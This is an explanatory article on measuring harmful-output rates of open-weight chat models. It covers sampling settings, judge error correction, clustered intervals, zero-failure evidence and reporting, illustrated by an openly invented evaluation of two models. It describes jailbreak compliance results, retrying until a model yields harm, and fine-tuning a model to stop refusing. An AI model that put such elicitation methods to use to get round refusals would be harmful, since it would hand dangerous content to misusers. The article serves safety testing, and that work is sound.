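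The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, signatories should elicit a model's abilities (bring out what it can do rather than accept its first response) at least as well as the people who might realistically misuse it. With an open-weight model, those people can retry without limit, choose any decoding setting and fine-tune, so a single greedy run of the released version would probably not meet that standard.

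In September 2025, the US government centre CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Sampling noise can't explain a gap that wide, and a change of temperature would need an enormous effect to close it. But this result doesn't give the harm rate for plain requests, which is what most users would need to know.

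### A minimum test plan

The plan below uses 300 prompts, some plain and some adversarial. The numbers are a starting point for a small team.

| User | Test | Responses | Result to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the defaults | Five responses per prompt in each of three set-ups: vLLM with the publisher's file, llama.cpp with a 4-bit version, and Ollama's package | 4,500 | Average harm rate in each set-up |
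| Changes settings for style | Ten responses per prompt at temperatures 1.5 and 2.0, with min-p at 0.05 | 6,000 | Average harm rate, at-least-one-in-10 rate and share of incoherent responses |
| Retries | Importance sampling on 100 randomly chosen prompts, with 500 samples each, at the tested setting that looks worst for repeated attempts | 50,000 | Estimated at-least-one-in-k rates for 10, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts |
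| Fine-tunes | Capability tests in the most dangerous subjects on a version that no longer refuses, with several attempts per task | Depends on the tasks | Capability compared with a stated danger threshold and with existing open models |

The first three tests require 60,500 responses, plus the responses needed to build the proposal model and time to read flagged answers. A team that can't run the third test can instead draw 100 direct samples for each of the 100 prompts and limit its claims to 100 attempts or fewer.

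The fine-tuning test needs expertise and security that few outside evaluators have. The developer of a model with advanced skills in biology or hacking should run this test before release, because it can't recall the model afterwards. A company choosing among models that are already public can skip the test and focus on the first two, using the exact package, program and settings it plans to deploy.

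## Working through a complete evaluation and reporting it

Suppose a company wants to build a writing app on an open-weight chat model called Alder. The app would let customers change the temperature and truncation, and would suspend any customer after the model refuses them ten times. The company, the models and all their results are invented.

### The plan

The company writes its plan before collecting any responses, so that nobody can pick a flattering metric afterwards. This step, called preregistration, counts as best practice in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union. The plan says:

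- The evaluation asks whether a customer who sends the same harmful request ten times would get a harmful answer. The main metric is therefore the at-least-one-in-10 rate, with the average harm rate beside it.
- The test set is 300 harmful requests, drawn at random from a larger collection, with one wording of each.
- The eight settings are temperatures 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.3, each with the developer's recommended truncation and with none. The developer recommends 0.6 with truncation.
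- Customers may use a setting only if the upper end of the 95% interval for its at-least-one-in-10 rate is below 2%.
- The judge runs at temperature 0. In earlier projects it flagged 20 of 10,000 responses that people had labelled safe, a false positive rate of 0.2%, and 180 of 200 that they had labelled harmful, a sensitivity of 90%.

### The screen and the fresh samples

For the screen, the company draws five responses per prompt at each setting, 12,000 in all. The judge flags between 2 and 11 of the 1,500 responses at each setting, and its errors alone would produce about three flags. Temperature 1.0 without truncation has the most flags, so the company draws 50 new responses per prompt at that setting and another 50 at the recommended settings.

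| Fresh samples | Recommended settings | Temperature 1.0, no truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Flagged responses | 31 | 75 |
| Prompts with at least one flag | 30 | 42 |

At temperature 1.0, the flagged share fell from 0.73% in the screen to 0.50% in the fresh samples. A drop like this is expected after picking the highest of eight noisy results.

### From 75 flags to a harm rate

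Taken at face value, the flags mean that 14% of prompts gave a harmful answer within 50 attempts at temperature 1.0. Most of those prompts are probably the judge's mistakes. A false positive rate of 0.2% on nearly 15,000 safe responses produces about 30 wrong flags, and if they fall at random, the number of prompts they touch is about

$$300 \times (1 - 0.998^{50}) \approx 28.6$$

The corrected average harm rate is (0.5 − 0.2) / (90 − 0.2), or about 0.33%. That is about 50 harmful responses, of which the judge flagged about 45. A similar correction for prompts divides the share without a flag, 86%, by the share expected to have no false flags, 90.5%. This gives 95% of prompts without a correctly flagged response, so only about 15 prompts have one. At the recommended settings, the judge flagged 31 responses, about as many as it would flag if none of Alder's responses were harmful.

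These corrections estimate how many flags are wrong but don't identify which ones. Two people therefore read all 106 flagged responses, which takes each about three and a half hours at two minutes per response. They find no harmful responses at the recommended settings and confirm 44 at temperature 1.0, from 14 prompts. One prompt produces 12 of them, four others produce 8, 6, 4 and 3, two produce 2 each, and seven produce 1 each.

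The confirmed average harm rate is 44 in 15,000, or 0.29%. Correcting for the tenth of harmful responses that the judge misses raises it to 0.33%. The unbiased estimator gives an at-least-one-in-10 rate of 1.9%. The at-least-one-in-50 rate is 14 in 300, or 4.7%, a third of the 14% calculated from the raw flags.

### Putting intervals on the results

The 95% interval around the confirmed rate of 0.29% depends on the claim being made. If the claim covers only these 300 prompts, the only uncertainty that matters comes from the random sampling of responses, and the interval runs from about 0.2% to 0.4%. If the claim covers harmful requests in general, the standard error is clustered by prompt. It is then 0.11 percentage points, two and a half times the unclustered one, and the interval runs from about 0.1% to 0.5%.

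If nobody had read the flags, the company would also have to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. With $q$ for the flagged share, $a$ for the false positive rate, $s$ for the sensitivity and $\hat p$ for the corrected harm rate, the standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat p) \approx \frac{1}{s-a}\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}(q)^2 + (1-\hat p)^2\,\mathrm{SE}(a)^2 + \hat p^2\,\mathrm{SE}(s)^2}$$

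The last term hardly matters when harm is rare, because it is multiplied by $\hat p^2$. The middle term can dominate. The table shows the interval around 0.33% for validation sets of different sizes, all with a measured false positive rate of 0.2%.

| Safe responses used to test the judge | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20 points | below zero to 0.73% |
| 10,000 | 0.14 points | 0.06% to 0.61% |
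| Error rates known exactly | 0.13 points | 0.08% to 0.59% |

If the company had labelled only 1,000 safe responses, it could not have ruled out that every flag was a mistake. Reading the 75 flagged responses removes the middle term and takes far less work than labelling 10,000 safe ones.

The interval for the at-least-one-in-10 rate at temperature 1.0 is about 0.7% to 3.1%. Its upper end exceeds the plan's 2% limit, so this setting fails. At the recommended settings, none of the 300 prompts produced confirmed harm in 50 attempts, which puts the upper bound at about 1%, or 1.1% after allowing for missed harm. The recommended settings pass, and the company locks the app to them because the other six settings have only been screened.

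### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Before committing to Alder, the company tests a rival, Birch, with the same 300 prompts, the same judge and readers, and 50 responses per prompt at temperature 1.0 without truncation. The readers confirm 78 harmful responses on 18 prompts.

| Metric | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rate | 0.29% | 0.52% |
| At-least-one-in-10 rate | 1.9% | 3.1% |
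| At-least-one-in-50 rate | 4.7% | 6.0% |

A paired analysis subtracts Alder's harm rate from Birch's on each prompt and then treats the 300 differences as the data. Their mean is 0.23 percentage points and their standard deviation is 1.45 points, so the standard error is

$$\frac{1.45}{\sqrt{300}} \approx 0.084 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval for the gap is 0.06 to 0.39 points, which excludes zero. If the company had treated the results as coming from unrelated sets of prompts, the standard error would have been 0.20 points and the interval would have run from −0.17 to 0.62. Pairing helps because ten of the prompts yield harm with both models.

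The normal approximation behind these intervals is rough with so few failing prompts, so the company uses a permutation test, which doesn't rely on it. If the models were equally safe, swapping their results on any prompt would not change the expected gap. The company therefore swaps results on randomly chosen prompts, repeats this many times, and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the observed one. This happens in about 0.6% of the shuffles.

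The at-least-one-in-50 rates are much weaker evidence of a difference between the models. Four prompts produced harm only with Alder and eight only with Birch, while both models had the same result on the other 288. If each of the 12 were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as four to eight would happen 39% of the time.

Suppose instead that Birch's developer had already published an at-least-one-in-10 rate of 3.1%, and the company compared it with its own at-least-one-in-50 rate of 4.7% for Alder. Alder would look about 50% more dangerous than Birch, although it is the safer model on every metric in the table. The comparison fails Chouldechova and colleagues' test of conceptual coherence because the two rates cover different numbers of attempts. Because the company saved all 50 responses, it can compute Alder's at-least-one-in-10 rate, 1.9%, and compare that with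 Birch's 3.1%.

Comparisons with one response per prompt need far larger test sets. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that two unpaired runs of 520 prompts each, the size of AdvBench, would detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% only 22.6% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,679 prompts per model. A paired test may need fewer, depending on how often the two models fail on the same prompts.

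### What a result with no failures is worth

Alder's clean result at the recommended settings is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on the harm rate that the company is worried about. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result would be under two hypotheses. Under the first, risk is elevated and each trial has a harm rate of $p_u$. Under the second, risk is acceptable and the rate is a fraction $r$ of that. For $n$ independent trials without any harm, the ratio is

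$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-r\,p_u}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated versus acceptable risk by $\Lambda_0$ gives the new odds. A value of 0.1 cuts the odds tenfold, and a value near 1 leaves them almost unchanged. With 520 trials and $r = 0.5$, a clean result cuts the odds by a factor of nearly 14 if the elevated rate is 1%, but only by a factor of 1.3 if it is 0.1%.

Finding no harmful responses can be stronger evidence than finding one. If the elevated rate is 1%, we would expect about five harmful responses in 520 trials, so finding only one favours the safer hypothesis, though less strongly than finding none. When the elevated rate is low enough, one harmful response is evidence against the model, and is stronger than the evidence a clean result would provide in its favour. For $r = 0.5$, the two results are equally informative at an elevated rate of about $0.69/n$,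 which is 0.13% for 520 trials. This threshold is inversely proportional to $n$, so with ten times as many trials, a clean result is the stronger evidence down to a rate one tenth as high.

The lowest rate that a clean result can address also falls as $1/n$. To bring the likelihood ratio down to a chosen threshold $\tau$ with $N$ trials, the elevated rate has to be at least

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N(1-r)}$$

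A clean result on 300 trials can shift the odds tenfold only for harms that occur at a rate of about 1.5% or more. Kaur treats 100,000 trials as the most a benchmark could feasibly contain. With that many, even a twofold shift is possible only for rates of about 0.0014% or more, so developers worried about rarer harm would have to rely on other evidence.

This analysis depends on what counts as an independent trial. Alder's clean run has 15,000 responses but only 300 prompts. The table is based on assumed harm rates of 0.1% for elevated risk and 0.05% for acceptable risk.

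| How harm would be distributed | Independent trials | Odds of elevated risk fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on prompts that always fail | 300 | 1.2 |
| Clustered as at temperature 1.0 | about 2,400 | 3.3 |
| Spread evenly over all prompts | 15,000 | about 1,800 |

The middle row uses the **design effect**, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. With $m$ responses per prompt and a correlation $\rho$ between responses to the same prompt, it is $1+(m-1)\rho$. Alder's harmful responses at temperature 1.0 give a design effect of about 6.3, and dividing 15,000 by that gives about 2,400. The company has to use the design effect from temperature 1.0 because a run with no harmful responses contains no information about how harm clusters. Kaur calls this substitution a rough approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model where clustering matters.

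The number of clean trials needed also depends on the hypotheses being compared. Kaur derives the threshold from the cost of releasing an unsafe model relative to the cost of a needless delay. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as costly and the prior odds are even, $\tau$ is 0.01. Reaching that threshold takes 915 clean trials when the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, but only 509 if the acceptable rate is 0.1%. Two evaluators can therefore agree on the data and the formula and still disagree about whether a clean result is enough, so a report should state both rates and the prior odds.

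A more searching test can provide stronger evidence than a larger one. Suppose a team of skilled testers would elicit harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt by that team cuts the odds of elevated risk by a factor of nine, about the same reduction as 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would give if the elevated rate were 0.1%. The whole attempt counts as one trial, however many messages the testers sent, because each message depended on the last answer. The 90% figure has to be measured on a positive control, a model already known to be unsafe. The company could also run its own test on a copy of Alder fine-tuned to stop refusing. A clean result on that copy would show that something in the pipeline was broken.

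None of this covers prompts unlike those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, though, so the benchmark prompts might still resemble what attackers send.

### What to report

Readers need to know what each reported number counts. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts with a harmful response, but not the average harm rate. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from leading developers, Kaur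 found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* includes a 22-field template for reporting a result with no failures. The table below compares a shorter list of fields for sampled evaluations with that template and the International Network's guidance.

| What to report | Entry for Alder at temperature 1.0 | Kaur's template | International Network |
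|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding settings | Temperature 1.0; top-p, top-k and min-p off | No | Yes |
| Length limit | 2,048 tokens, with the share of responses that reached it | No | Not by name |
| Samples and seeds | 50 per prompt, each with its own seed | Samples only | Samples only |
| Engine and model version | Program and version, GPU type, batch limit, number format | No | Mostly |
| Judge and its errors | Name, prompt and temperature; 20 of 10,000 safe responses flagged, 180 of 200 harmful ones | No | Check against human labels |
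| Human review | 75 flags read by two people, 44 confirmed | No | Checks on a sample |
| Metric, with $k$ | Average 0.29%; at least one in 10, 1.9%; at least one in 50, 4.7% | Exact counts and trial unit | Yes |
| Intervals | 0.1% to 0.5% for the average, clustered by prompt | Yes, with clustering | Yes, clustering not mentioned |
| Settings tried | Eight, with the screening result for each | No | Yes |

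Kaur's template is strongest on how much a clean result proves, but an evaluator who followed it alone could leave out the temperature. The International Network's guidance is strongest on how to run a test, though relying only on that guidance could lead an evaluator to publish error bars that are far too narrow.

### How the official guidance fits a safety test

In January 2026, CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices, and took public comments on it until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

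In a companion report on the statistics, AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each test item and split the variance of a score into its sources. They tried the method on 22 language models and three capability benchmarks. Like the beta-binomial fit, the method pools information across prompts.

The International Network based its July 2026 guidance on the NIST draft but wrote it mainly for capability tests. The guidance does not cover red teaming, including automated tests of refusals, or tests of how a model is inclined to behave. Evaluators can still use most of its advice for a safety test, but two points need adapting.

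The first is the advice to choose settings using 70% to 80% of the items and report results from the rest, a split the International Network calls a rule of thumb. Alder's evaluation used fresh responses but the same 300 prompts, so the model may do unusually badly on those prompts at the chosen setting. Holding back 60 prompts would avoid that, but if about 5% of prompts yield harm, only about three of the 60 would be expected to fail. Writing new prompts for the final run is better when the budget allows.

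Checking the judge against people on a representative sample also works less well when harm is rare. A random sample of 200 of Alder's responses at temperature 1.0 would contain only one flagged response on average. The people checking the judge should read the flagged responses first, then a random sample of the others.

### A version for a small budget

The full evaluation of Alder took 42,000 responses, and the comparison with Birch another 15,000. The International Network leaves open what evaluators with limited resources should put first. For a test of refusals, a small team could begin with this:

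1. Choose two settings in advance, the recommended one and the most permissive one that users can select, and skip the screen. With no winner to pick, there is no selection bias to correct.
2. Draw ten responses to each of 200 prompts at both settings, which makes 4,000 in all.
3. Read every flagged response. A judge with a 0.2% false positive rate would produce about eight wrong flags.
4. Report the average harm rate and the at-least-one-in-10 rate, with intervals clustered by prompt, and publish the settings and the full log.

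If the second setting were temperature 1.0 without truncation, this version would probably have found Alder's problem. The team could expect about six harmful responses at that setting, on about four prompts. The standard error of the average harm rate would be about 0.17 percentage points, too large to tell whether the rate was nearer 0.1% or 0.5%. Finding no harmful responses would only put an upper bound of about 1.5% on the share of failing prompts. If even 4,000 responses are too many, the team should drop the second setting before it cuts the number of prompts, and limit its claims to the setting it tested.
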